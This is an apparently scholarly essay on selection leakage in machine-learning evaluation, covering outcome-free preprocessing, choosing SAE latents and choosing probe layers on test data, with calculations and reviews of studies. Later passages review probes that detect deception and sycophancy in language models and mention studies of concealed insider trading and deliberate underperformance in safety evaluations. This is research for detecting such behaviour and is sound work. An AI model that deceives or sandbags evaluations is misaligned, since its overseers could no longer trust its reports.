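### Selection that never uses the outcome

Screening predictors before holding out test data is not entirely safe even when the screening ignores the outcome, although *The Elements of Statistical Learning* allows it. In *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, Moscovich and Rosset show that such screening can make the cross-validated error too high or too low. They examined 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation, and seven had first done some outcome-free processing on the whole data set.

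Their simplest example involves rare categories. Suppose each case comes from one of 20 equally common towns, and every case in a town has the same outcome. The towns' outcomes vary around zero with a variance of 1. A researcher with 21 cases decides that a town with only one case is too rare to model, so the model predicts zero for it. For any other town, the model predicts the outcome seen in the training cases, which is exactly right. The researcher applies the rule for rare towns to all 21 cases and then runs leave-one-out cross-validation.

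A held-out case counts towards the threshold for its own town. If at least one of the other 20 cases comes from the same town, the total reaches two, so the model keeps the town and predicts perfectly. The prediction fails only if none of the 20 shares the town, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, so the average cross-validated squared error is 0.36. A new case does not count towards the threshold, so its town must already appear at least twice among the 21. The probability that it does not is 0.72, and so is the average squared error on new cases. This is twice the cross-validated figure, although the researcher never looked at an outcome when grouping the towns. With 101 cases instead of 21, the error falls to about 0.04 on new cases and 0.006 in cross-validation, and the gap almost disappears.

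Keeping the predictors with the highest variance can have the opposite effect, making the cross-validated error too high. A predictor is more likely to pass this filter if the held-out case has an extreme value on it. The model multiplies that value by an imperfectly estimated weight, which magnifies the error. New cases have less extreme values on average, so the model predicts them with less error. In one of the simulations by Moscovich and Rosset, with 100 predictors and 20 to 25 training cases, this bias would have led a researcher to reject a useful model in favour of always predicting zero. In their examples the bias fades as the number of cases grows, but with a fixed number of cases it can grow without limit as predictors are added.

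When the predictors have no relation to the outcome, outcome-free processing leaves the expected AUC at 0.5, because the held-out outcomes remain unrelated to everything that goes into the predictions. Such processing can distort the apparent strength of a real relationship, but it cannot produce the perfect scores that supervised selection produces on random labels.

On real data the distortion has usually been small. Roth's results for rescaling were near zero, and Rosenblatt and colleagues found that using all the data to correct for differences between scanning sites changed correlations by at most 0.01. Using all the data to remove the influence of background variables lowered the correlations by 0.02 to 0.09 in the sample of 424 to 605 young people, so here too the bias can make a model look worse.

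Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, found somewhat larger effects when predicting autism from the scans of 871 people at 17 sites, holding out one site at a time. Using the held-out site's own scans, without diagnoses, to correct for its scanner raised the AUC by 0.031 for a random forest and 0.024 for a combination of models, but made no difference for a graph neural network. These figures are upper limits on the effect of the leak, because the strict version used for comparison did not correct the held-out site at all. Whether the practice is a mistake also depends on how people will use the model. A hospital that can collect a batch of scans before making any diagnoses could apply the same correction, so the higher score would be the relevant one there.

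The study of 508 compounds used clustering to thin its descriptors and repeated the clustering for every held-out compound, so this kind of leak does not affect its 78% score. If all 508 compounds had been clustered once, each would have helped to define its own cluster, and the method would have favoured descriptors on which that compound fits the cluster well. The score would then probably have been slightly too high, as with the towns, if the clusters track mutagenicity. If the method instead favoured descriptors on which the compound has extreme values, the score could have been too low. One compound in 508 has little influence on a cluster, but with 2,525 descriptors, many must lie close to the cut-off, so the bias need not be zero. This bias could not have produced the whole 28-point lead over guessing, provided that the clustering ignored the mutagenicity results.

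A sparse autoencoder also learns its latents without labels, so training it on text that includes the test prompts raises the same problem. Suppose a laboratory trains one on a billion tokens, of which the test prompts supply 10,000. Leaving those prompts out would hardly change the latents for a common property, such as whether a text is in French. But the autoencoder may form a latent for an obscure subject only because the test prompts mention it. The subjects of the test prompts are then more likely to have latents than the subjects of new prompts, so a probe that relies on those latents will score higher on the test prompts than it would on new ones. The risk is greater if the laboratory trains the autoencoder on a small collection built around the test prompts.

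This reasoning assumes that the autoencoder's training text contains no labels. Some benchmarks include the answer with each question. An autoencoder trained on such text could form latents that reflect the answers, and the argument that random labels must stay unpredictable would no longer apply.

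## Does the same leakage arise when SAE latents are chosen on the data that test them?

Choosing latents on the prompts that later test them causes selection leakage, just as it does with genes or molecular descriptors. An SAE has thousands of latents, so some will separate any small set of labelled prompts by chance. The size of the effect in practice is less certain, because no study appears to have compared scores on the same prompts when latents are chosen before and after holding out test data. Calculations suggest that the inflation can be severe with a few dozen prompts and is small for a single latent tested on thousands of prompts. Most of the main published evaluations hold out test data before choosing latents.

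### Where test prompts can enter

A typical search for a latent goes as follows.

1. Collect prompts and label them, for example as French or not French.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record every latent's activation, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
3. Rank the latents by how well they separate the labels, using the difference in mean activation, the correlation with the label, or the AUC.
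4. Keep the best latent, or the best k.
5. If k is more than one, fit a probe to the latents that remain.
6. Report how well the latent or probe separates the labels.

Recording activations on test prompts in step 2 causes no leakage, because it doesn't use the labels. Leakage usually occurs in step 3, which corresponds to ranking genes by diagnosis. Test prompts can also influence the selection when a researcher sees the result of step 6 and goes back to try another k, another SAE or another way of averaging over tokens. Even step 1 can cause leakage if the researcher drops or rewrites prompts on which a favoured latent fails.

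When the predictor is a single latent, choosing the latent is the same as choosing the model. It is easy to make that choice on the test data by mistake, because nobody fits any weights to the prompts and held-out data can seem unnecessary. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes a related criticism of correlating latents with task labels, which it describes as the most direct way to validate them but one that "suffers critically from multiple testing issues".

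### How well the best null latent scores

A null latent's AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts in the two classes. With 25 prompts in each class, this is 0.082. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 independent null latents. The median score of the best one is the AUC that a single null latent exceeds with a probability of ln 2/16,384, or about 1 in 24,000. On a normal curve, that point lies 3.93 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an AUC of 0.82. The exact distribution has slightly thinner tails, which lowers the figure to 0.81. With 1,000 prompts in each class, the standard deviation is only 0.013 and the best null latent reaches 0.55.

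Keeping several latents makes the problem worse, as it did with genes. The table estimates the cross-validated AUC of a probe that combines the best 16 or 128 null latents, when the researcher first ranks the latents on all the prompts. The estimates use the earlier formula for a simple classifier, and the true AUC is 0.5 throughout.

| Prompts per class | Best single latent | Probe on the best 16 | Probe on the best 128 |
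|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

A wider SAE changes these figures only a little. With 131,072 latents, the best single null latent reaches 0.84 with 25 prompts per class and 0.56 with 1,000.

Tan and colleagues' search for a Portuguese latent shows that a perfect score on a very small test can be weak evidence. If a null latent has a different activation on each of their twenty reserved sentences, the eight Portuguese sentences are equally likely to occupy any of 125,970 possible sets of ranks, and only one set gives an AUC of 1. Among 131,072 independent null latents, we would therefore expect about one to score perfectly by chance, and the probability that at least one does is about 65%. The agents' perfect score was good evidence only because they did not use those sentences in their search.

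### Silent, sparse and correlated latents

Fewer latents in a real SAE can score well by chance than these calculations assume, because most latents are inactive on most tokens. One of the SAEs tested in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* has about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are active on an average token. If a researcher records only the last token of 50 prompts, there are about 5,700 nonzero activations, so at least 95% of the latents are inactive on every recorded token. Each of these latents gives all the prompts the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 and the search cannot select it as the best predictor.

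Latents that fire rarely also cannot reach a high AUC. One that fires on only five of the 50 prompts can reach at most 0.60, if all five are positive. If a null latent fires on a share q of the prompts, ties among the others multiply the standard deviation of its AUC by about √(1 − (1 − q)³), which is 0.17 for a latent that fires on 1% of prompts. With 1,000 prompts per class, the best of 16,384 such latents would reach an AUC of about 0.51, instead of 0.55 without ties.

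The way researchers record or filter activations can weaken this protection. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next. If researchers average its activation over 128 tokens per prompt, it will be active somewhere in 72% of prompts, which gives its scores far more variation that could match the labels by chance. Real text stays on a subject, so firing is more clustered and the true share is lower. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), one selection rule is limited to latents that fire at the final position on at least 10% of the prompts in a separate selection set. This filter removes most candidates, but those latents had little chance of a high score anyway.

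Correlated latents, like correlated genes, also provide fewer independent opportunities for a high score to arise by chance. Wide SAEs often split one concept among several latents, which then respond to similar texts. This correlation lowers the best single score only modestly. If 16,384 latents behaved like 1,000 independent ones, the best null AUC with 25 prompts per class would fall from 0.81 to 0.76.

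### When one latent really does track the label

Suppose one latent has a true AUC of 0.95. With 25 prompts per class, its measured AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so it will almost always score higher than the best null latent, which reaches 0.81. Leakage will therefore inflate its score only slightly, as with a strongly predictive gene.

A latent with a true AUC of 0.70, however, will usually score below the best null latent, because its measured AUC varies by only about 0.07. Under the naive order, the researcher would then report an AUC of about 0.81 for a latent that carries no information and miss the useful one. Holding out test prompts would not make the search find the useful latent, but the chosen one would score about 0.5 on new prompts, which would reveal that the search had failed. With 1,000 prompts per class, the useful latent would almost always score highest.

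### Choosing the method before seeing the test score

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tests probes built on latents across 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising Python code to judging whether a headline ran on the front page. The researchers chose 16 or 128 latents for each task using only the training prompts, following the proper order described earlier. Each task had at least 100 separate test prompts, and 1,945 on average.

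They also tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had other methods. Their baselines were five standard classifiers applied directly to the model's activations. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data, which came from the training prompts, and only then looked at that method's test AUC. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added, and compared the two test scores. They call this the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow. They point out that if they had instead built probes from many SAEs and kept the one that did best on the test set, they could have wrongly concluded that SAEs were better than the baselines.

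If an SAE probe scores best on validation data by luck, this rule picks it, which can lower the test AUC but does not inflate it. With plenty of balanced training data, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes either.

The researchers may have used the naive order for the validation scores themselves. The paper describes ranking latents on the whole training set and tuning the probe by cross-validation or a further split within that set. If the ranking was not repeated for each split, the validation prompts had already helped to choose the latents. The effect could be large, since the table above shows that 16 null latents can reach a validation AUC of 0.99 on 50 prompts. The rule would then pick SAE probes too often when data are scarce. It did pick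 them in most such cases, but Kantamneni and colleagues explain this by ties, because most methods had perfect validation scores on so few prompts and ties were broken in favour of SAE probes. Neither problem affects the fairness of the test scores, and the best SAE probe still did worse than the best baseline when the researchers compared them directly on test AUC.

They acknowledge one leak, "a slight leakage of test data", because they used average test AUC to decide which SAEs to study and how many latents to keep. The effect was probably small. If a typical task's AUC has a standard error of 0.02, the average over 113 tasks has a standard error of about 0.002, so picking the best of several dozen settings could add only a few thousandths to the average AUC. The leak also favoured SAE probes, which still did worse than the methods they were compared with.

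### Why the early result was more favourable

Kantamneni and Engels had been more hopeful in an earlier blog post, which concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. Using more than 60 tasks and training sets of 2 to 1,024 prompts, they found that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training prompts. They later added a note saying that their results had become "substantially more negative".

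The post used test scores to make two choices, so selection leakage is a possible explanation. The researchers tried SAEs of various widths and kept the one that most often beat the baselines on test AUC. They also picked the best of the five baselines by its test AUC, which they acknowledged was a way to "cheat" in the baselines' favour. These leaks work in opposite directions, and the second was probably larger because the researchers chose a baseline afresh for each comparison but chose the SAE only once for the whole study.

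By a rough calculation, picking the best of five equally good methods by test score adds about 0.013 to the baseline's AUC. With 300 test prompts and an AUC near 0.8, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.026. The methods share the same test prompts, so their errors are correlated, and the calculation assumes a correlation of 0.8. The actual gain was probably smaller, since logistic regression was usually the best. Removing both leaks should therefore have helped SAE probes a little, and cannot explain why the results became worse for them.

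The change in the question explains more, because a method can win 27% of comparisons and still be a poor addition if nobody can tell in advance when it will win. Subhash and Josh also noted that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when training data were scarce. The later rule measures what a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes without knowing the test scores, and it showed no gain.

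Another reversal came from strengthening the baselines. The share of tasks won by SAE probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when the probes used each latent's highest activation over all the tokens, while the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the baselines combine tokens too and used validation scores to choose between the pooled and last-token versions. These percentages correspond to one, nine and four tasks out of 46, although the paper describes a sample of 60, so the changes involve a handful of tasks.

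Holding out test prompts also doesn't protect against accidental patterns that run through the whole data set. One latent distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with a test AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that data set, the AI text was more likely to end with a full stop and the human text with a space. Another latent reached about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, apparently because it tracked the length of the text. Because these patterns occur in both the training and test prompts, the latents score well even on properly held-out data, but they would fail on text without the same patterns.

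### The splits in SAEBench

Developers of a new kind of SAE usually compare it with others on *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Its original probing test has 35 yes-or-no tasks drawn from five data sets, including professions, product reviews and programming languages. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The benchmark averages each latent's activation over the text, keeps the one, two or five latents whose averages differ most between the classes, fits a logistic regression on them, and scores it on held-out examples.

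The description does not explicitly state that the ranking uses only the 4,000 training examples, but using all 5,000 would make little difference. With two equal classes and 65,536 independent latents unrelated to the class, the best latent would reach an AUC of about 0.53 by chance on 5,000 examples. Latents for languages or professions separate their classes far better than that, so the same ones would almost always be chosen whether the test examples were held out before or after the ranking.

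Two other tests in the benchmark clearly use separate data for choosing latents and for scoring the results. The first checks for "absorption", in which a latent for words beginning with S, for example, fails to fire on some of them because a more specific latent fires instead. It finds the main latent for each letter on training words and looks for failures on test words. The second checks whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. According to *SAEBench* (2025), this test selects the latents using 7,000 examples and scores the result on a separate 3,000.

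The unlearning test, which aims to make a model forget dangerous biology while keeping its other knowledge, is less strict. The benchmark ranks latents on two collections of ordinary text, which keeps the test questions out of the ranking. But it then tries various numbers of latents, intervention strengths and filtering thresholds, and reports the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among the settings that preserve at least 99% accuracy elsewhere. Because the test questions are used to choose the setting, the reported result somewhat overstates the forgetting. The bias matters less for comparing SAEs, because every SAE gets the same search, but an SAE whose scores vary more between settings will benefit more.

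### How noisy the benchmark scores are

The benchmark later added a second probing test, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues. It covers 113 data sets and uses cross-validation to choose the probes' settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared the two tests by running each five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any differences among a test's five scores were noise.

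| Probing test | Latents in probe | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Later version | 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Later version | 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The last column shows the smallest statistically significant difference between two single scores. In the original test, the score for a single latent was about three times as noisy as the score for five. This may be because a different sample of prompts can rank a different latent first, and a probe with only one latent has no others to compensate. Scores in the later version are much less noisy. Averaging over 113 tasks instead of 35 would reduce independent noise by a factor of only 1.8, so its design must help in other ways.

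Even so, this version does not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture from three random seeds each. On both the original test with one latent and the later version with 16, a different variant scored highest for each seed. When a developer trains each variant once and publishes the highest score, that score partly reflects luck, even if every latent was chosen without using the test data. This bias comes from choosing among finished models, and Boulesteix and Strobl also found it with tumour classifiers.

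Chanin also made artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents on them. Some of the probing tasks involve detecting a rare feature that the SAE is unlikely to have learned. These tasks serve as negative controls, because a good SAE has no matching latent. They are not exact tests for selection leakage, though. Some rare features can appear only when a more common "parent" feature does, so a latent for the parent gives real information about them.

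### Testing a latent's description on new text

Clean selection matters more in social science than in most other uses of latents, because the effects social scientists look for are weak. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, studied what makes people click on a headline, what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches in Congress, and what goes with a high restaurant rating. They trained small SAEs, with roughly a thousand latents, on numerical summaries of the texts, then used the lasso to pick the 20 latents that best predicted the outcome in the training texts.

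A language model read texts that activated each chosen latent strongly or weakly and wrote a short description, such as "asks a question directly to the reader". A second model read held-out texts and marked whether each description applied. Movva and colleagues tested these marks, rather than the latents themselves, against the outcome. The held-out sets contained about 4,400 headline examples, 10,000 restaurant reviews and 12,000 speeches.

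This tests the whole procedure, including the wording. A description can predict worse than its latent if it fits the latent badly, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the latent or concept, ignoring its sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they show that

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ,

where δ is zero when the description applies to exactly the texts that activate the latent, and grows as the two diverge. The inequality concerns true averages. If S(latent) comes from the texts that were used to choose the latent, it is probably too high, and the guarantee for the description is too generous.

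On held-out text, 45 of the 60 descriptions significantly predicted the outcome, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. The threshold was p < 0.0025, the usual 0.05 divided by the 20 descriptions tested for each data set. Dividing by 20 is enough only because the search used different texts from the test. If Movva and colleagues had searched and tested on the same texts, and all thousand latents were unrelated to the outcome, two or three would have fallen below 0.0025 by chance, and the search would tend to include them in its 20. With new texts, 20 descriptions unrelated to the outcome would produce an average of 0.05 false findings.

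Selection leakage can matter even with thousands of texts. All 20 descriptions together reached an AUC of 0.69, but 11 of the 15 that were individually significant had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.53. The best of a thousand latents unrelated to the outcome could reach about 0.53 on 4,400 examples if it were active on all of them, or 0.51 if it were active on a tenth. Choosing latents on the test data could therefore have produced individual AUCs much like these even if none of the latents were predictive. The held-out test gives good reason to believe that most of the 15 are real predictors.

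### A million neutrino events

At the other extreme, a study may have so much data that choosing latents barely raises their scores. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that estimates the direction a neutrino came from. Its data are simulated flashes of light in IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. The researchers split a million events into five separate sets: 75% to train the SAE, 10% to check how well it rebuilt the activations, 7% to search for latents, 6% to test the ones they found, and 2% for interventions.

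One of the SAE's 1,024 latents responds to events dominated by "auxiliary" pulses, which the detector recorded in less detail and which are more likely to be noise. Its AUC was 0.84 on the events reserved for testing. Another latent, which responds to bright events with few such pulses, had an AUC of 0.91.

Selection could hardly have inflated these scores even without the separate test events. The search set contained about 70,000 events. If only 5,000 were in each of the two classes being compared, the best of 1,024 latents unrelated to the classes would score only about 0.52. With this many independent events, chance alone produces only weak associations. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues warn that some of 1,024 latents may appear strongly associated with a concept purely by chance, which is a good reason for caution in a small study.

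Confounding was the greater danger. Events with many auxiliary pulses also tend to be dimmer, so a latent that tracks brightness can seem to track noise. When the researchers compared events with similar brightness, direction and numbers of pulses, the second latent's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.79, while the first latent's hardly changed. Several other candidates failed this comparison. They would have passed a test on a held-out set drawn from the same events, because the confounding is present there too.

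The latents found also depend on the SAE. The researchers trained four SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The latent for bright, clean events had a counterpart in all four and passed every check in three. The auxiliary latent passed only in the SAE where they first found it, although latents with a similar response appeared in others. The auxiliary latent's 0.84 is a fair score for that latent on new events, but another training run might not produce one that does as well.

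### The mechanism and its size

Choosing SAE latents on the test data inflates scores by the same mechanism as choosing genes or chemical descriptors that way, so separate evidence from language models isn't needed to establish that the leakage arises. An experiment could only show that the inflation is too small to matter in a particular case.

Without a study that compares choosing latents before and after holding out test data, researchers can only estimate the size of the inflation from calculation and from other fields. Similar formulas overstated the inflation for tumour scans and brain connections, and the figures for null latents probably do too, especially when researchers record only the last token and most latents are inactive. A large error is most likely when researchers use a few dozen hand-written prompts to search for a concept that the SAE represents poorly. On benchmarks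 with thousands of examples, selection is unlikely to inflate a single latent's AUC by more than a few hundredths, but it could inflate the AUC of a probe that combines a hundred weak latents by considerably more.

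## What happens when a probe's direction, layer or token position is chosen on the test data?

Choosing a probe's direction on the test data can produce a perfect score even when the data are pure noise, while choosing only its layer usually raises the AUC by a few hundredths. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and its direction is the list of weights. To build a probe, researchers fit the direction, choose the layer and token position that supply the activations, and often choose among several kinds of probe. Fitting the direction means searching a space with thousands of dimensions, but a model has only a few dozen layers, and a study usually compares a handful of probe types.

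### Fitting a direction to the test prompts

A linear probe with more inputs than prompts can match any set of labels exactly. A perfect match requires, for every prompt i,

w · x_i + b = y_i,

where x_i holds the prompt's activations, w is the direction, b is a constant and y_i is the label, +1 or −1. With 100 prompts and 8,192 activations, this gives 100 equations in 8,193 unknowns. Unless some prompt's activations are an exact weighted combination of the others', the equations have infinitely many solutions, even if a coin toss decided the labels. With 16,386 prompts, twice the number of unknowns, some direction would still separate randomly labelled prompts about half the time.

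A simpler probe reduces the problem but does not remove it. The difference-of-means direction runs from the average activation of one class to the average of the other, with no further fitting. If the labels are random, its AUC on the n prompts that produced it is about Φ(√(2d/n)), where d is the number of independent dimensions in the activations. If strong correlations reduced 8,192 activations to 50 independent dimensions, a direction computed from 100 prompts would still have an AUC of about 0.84 on those prompts, but 0.5 on new ones.

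### Choosing among 32 layers

The layer is a much smaller choice, provided that the researcher fits each layer's direction on other prompts. Suppose there are 32 layers and 100 test prompts, half in each class. Assume that every layer has the same true AUC, that the errors in the measured AUCs are roughly normal, and that the errors of any two layers have the same correlation ρ. On average, the best layer's measured AUC exceeds its true AUC by about

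2.07 × s × √(1 − ρ),

where s is the standard deviation of one layer's AUC and 2.07 is the average maximum of 32 standard normal draws. The correlation matters because an odd set of test prompts raises or lowers all the layers together, and only the remaining differences can make one layer win by luck. Neighbouring layers should be strongly correlated, since each one makes a limited change to the activations it receives.

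| True AUC of every layer | s | Gain if layers were independent | Gain if ρ = 0.8 | Gain if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.052 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

By comparison, the best of 16,384 independent null latents would reach an AUC above 0.7 on the same 100 prompts. The gain from choosing a layer is usually smaller than the table shows when some layers are clearly worse, because those layers are unlikely to be chosen. With 1,000 test prompts instead of 100, all the gains are about a third as large.

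Choosing the token position on the same prompts adds candidates. Five positions at each of 32 layers give 160 combinations, which raises the 2.07 in the formula to about 2.7. Errors may also be less correlated between positions than between neighbouring layers.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested whether the activations of four Polish language models, with 32 to 60 layers, distinguish 42 famous names from 42 invented ones. To measure how well chance alone can do, he shuffled the labels many times and picked the best layer again after each shuffle. In 5% of shuffles, the best layer's AUC exceeded a threshold of about 0.70 to 0.74. The calculation above, adapted to 84 prompts, puts that threshold at about 0.65 for 32 layers with ρ = 0.8, and at 0.70 for 60 independent layers. Refitting a probe to so few prompts adds variation that the calculation ignores,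 as would counting an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7.

The real probes easily passed the threshold, with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00. The threshold mattered more when Brzezinka tried to predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. One probe scored below its own threshold, and he calls even the best result, an AUC of 0.93, suggestive rather than established.

### Measured effects of choosing the layer

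The largest measured effect comes from models of brain activity rather than language. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, fitted probes at each stage of six networks that process electrical recordings from the scalp. Choosing the stage by its test score instead of its validation score raised the test score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 at most, over 36 combinations of model and task.

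Choosing the layer on the test data also affected a conclusion that researchers often report, that a middle layer works better than a network's output layer. A layer chosen this way can never score below the output layer on that data, because the output layer is one of the candidates. When Jeon and colleagues chose the layer on validation data, the output layer scored higher instead in 9 of the 36 cases.

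Luck on the test data does not explain all of these differences. If the layer chosen on the validation data is a poor one, its test score is lower and the difference grows, even if luck has not inflated the best layer's score. This could easily happen here, because the validation and test data often come from different people. One of the benchmarks has 159 test recordings from only four people.

In language models, the differences have been smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes 12 layers per model and picks the layer for each test fold using the other two folds. The best layer's accuracy was higher than the accuracy from this stricter procedure by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses cross-validation to select layers for detecting false answers, and found a bias of at most 0.010 when it checked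 its scores with nested cross-validation.

One reason is that many layers do about equally well. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 across the layers from three-eighths of the way through the network onwards. When the study picked the best direction for each layer on one held-out set and scored it on another, the layer it had used throughout came within 0.006 of the best layer.

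*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports that nested cross-validation shows no inflation from choosing the layer, but its experiment does not test this. It compares nested cross-validation, where the inner loop chooses how many dimensions the probe uses, with ordinary cross-validation, where that number is fixed at eight. The two scores differ by +0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another.

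A researcher can avoid the bias by fixing the layer in advance, but an arbitrary choice may reduce the probe's real accuracy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) finds that the choice hardly matters on an easy version of its task, where the AUC is close to 1 at every layer. On a harder version, the last layer was never the best, and the best layer scored 0.009 to 0.060 higher. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has trained on benchmark questions, avoids the choice by testing a single number defined before the analysis.

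### Which data recent studies use

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) appears to choose layers on the test data. Aiersilan gave three models true and false answers from four data sets of up to 400 items each, and trained probes on the activations from every layer. He split the data into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20%, or about 80 items, for testing. The main table reports the layer with the highest AUC, averaged over three runs. The paper scores its probes on the test split and does not mention using the validation split to pick a layer.

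The effect is probably small. The best-layer AUCs for the linear probe ranged from 0.904 to 1.000, and at 0.998 there is almost no room for inflation. For a true AUC of 0.9, the formula above gives a gain of about 0.03 if ρ = 0.8 and all 33 candidate layers are equally good. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model for all four data sets would lower the AUC by at most 0.02. He suggests those layers after seeing the same results, but a single layer chosen for four data sets can benefit much less from chance in each one.

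Picking layers this way also cannot explain Aiersilan's main result. In every comparison, the best probe beat the best method based on sampling several answers by at least 0.367. Aiersilan points out that another difference matters more, which is that the probes used the answer they were scoring, while the sampling methods measured only how much the model's own answers to the question varied.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose the layer for each probe without using the test data. They built probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each behaviour, they ran five-fold cross-validation on the training data at all 32 layers and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUC. This gave layer 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and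 19 for sycophancy.

For deception, the cross-validated AUC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so the layers were nearly tied on the training data. Choosing a layer also did not guarantee good results on other data. The best deception probe reached only 0.706 on role-play scenarios, and every high-stakes probe lost 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations. These drops are several times larger than the gain from choosing a layer on 100 test prompts.

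### When training and test data favour different layers

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether lie detectors still recognise falsehoods when a model plays someone who believes them, such as a flat-earther. The researchers used the standard validation rule to choose a layer for each detector. They set aside part of its training data for validation and took the earliest layer with the highest AUC. For most detectors in Llama 3.3 70B, this gave a layer near the middle of the network, but the rule failed for two probes, where it gave layers 4 and 5.

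One of these two, RepE, learns from true statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other, the self-description probe, learns from yes and no answers to a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" Early layers can probably separate such simple contrasts perfectly, and the rule takes the first layer that does. Von Klinski and colleagues instead chose the layers for these two probes by their scores on a separate set of role-play scenarios, which gave layers 22 and 36, and published the results for both choices. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

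| Probe | Layer | True answers as an assistant, false ones as a persona | Both answers under the persona's instructions | True answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE | 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.520 |
| RepE | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Self-description | 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.505 |
| Self-description | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |

The later layer raised the RepE probe's first score by 0.217, far more than chance would add if the layers were equally good. But it lowered the other two scores, and both versions of the probe failed when the true and false answers followed the same persona instructions. The role-play scenarios were not part of these tests, so choosing the layer on them is not strictly selection leakage. But they resemble the tests more closely than the training data does, and von Klinski and colleagues say this gives the two probes an advantage. Their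 own probe scored higher without this advantage, so choosing layers this way did not favour it.

According to von Klinski and colleagues, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which introduced these two probes, used the same rule. Bajwa and Poesio report that the 2025 paper used layer 22 of 80 and that its probe had an AUC of 0.964 on a role-play set. If the layer was chosen on that set, the score includes a small gain from selection. The paper's tests on concealed insider trading and on deliberate underperformance in safety evaluations would not have this problem, since they use other data.

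Choosing the layer on the test data also made probes look less sensitive to writing style in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). The study trained probes on medical facts in textbook style and measured how much worse they did on the same kind of material in another style, such as a clinical note. The average gap was 0.095 when it picked the best layer for each style on the held-out facts, and 0.160 when it picked one layer per model using only textbook-style validation data. Luck may account for some of the difference, but the layer picked for clinical notes may also really be better for them, and a user without labelled clinical notes could not find it.

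*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Yen trained probes on questions in which a passage contradicts what a model has memorised, then applied them to a different task, in which a model split biographies containing a false year into separate claims. The probes had to distinguish 108 claims in which the model restored the true year from 62 in which it copied the false one. The AUC was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28. It varied even between neighbouring layers, with 0.60, 0.91 and 0.63 at layers 18 to 20, so the assumption that the layers are equally good clearly fails here.

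Holding out some of the claims would not have solved this problem. Yen also scored random directions, and at layer 28 the middle 95% of them had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91. The two groups of claims differ so much that an arbitrary direction can separate them well, and probably would on new claims of the same kind too. After correcting for the 21 layers tested, Yen found that only layer 28 beat random directions, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. Choosing the layer by accuracy on the original questions had led to layer 20, where the AUC was 0.63.

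### A careful design with 100 prompts

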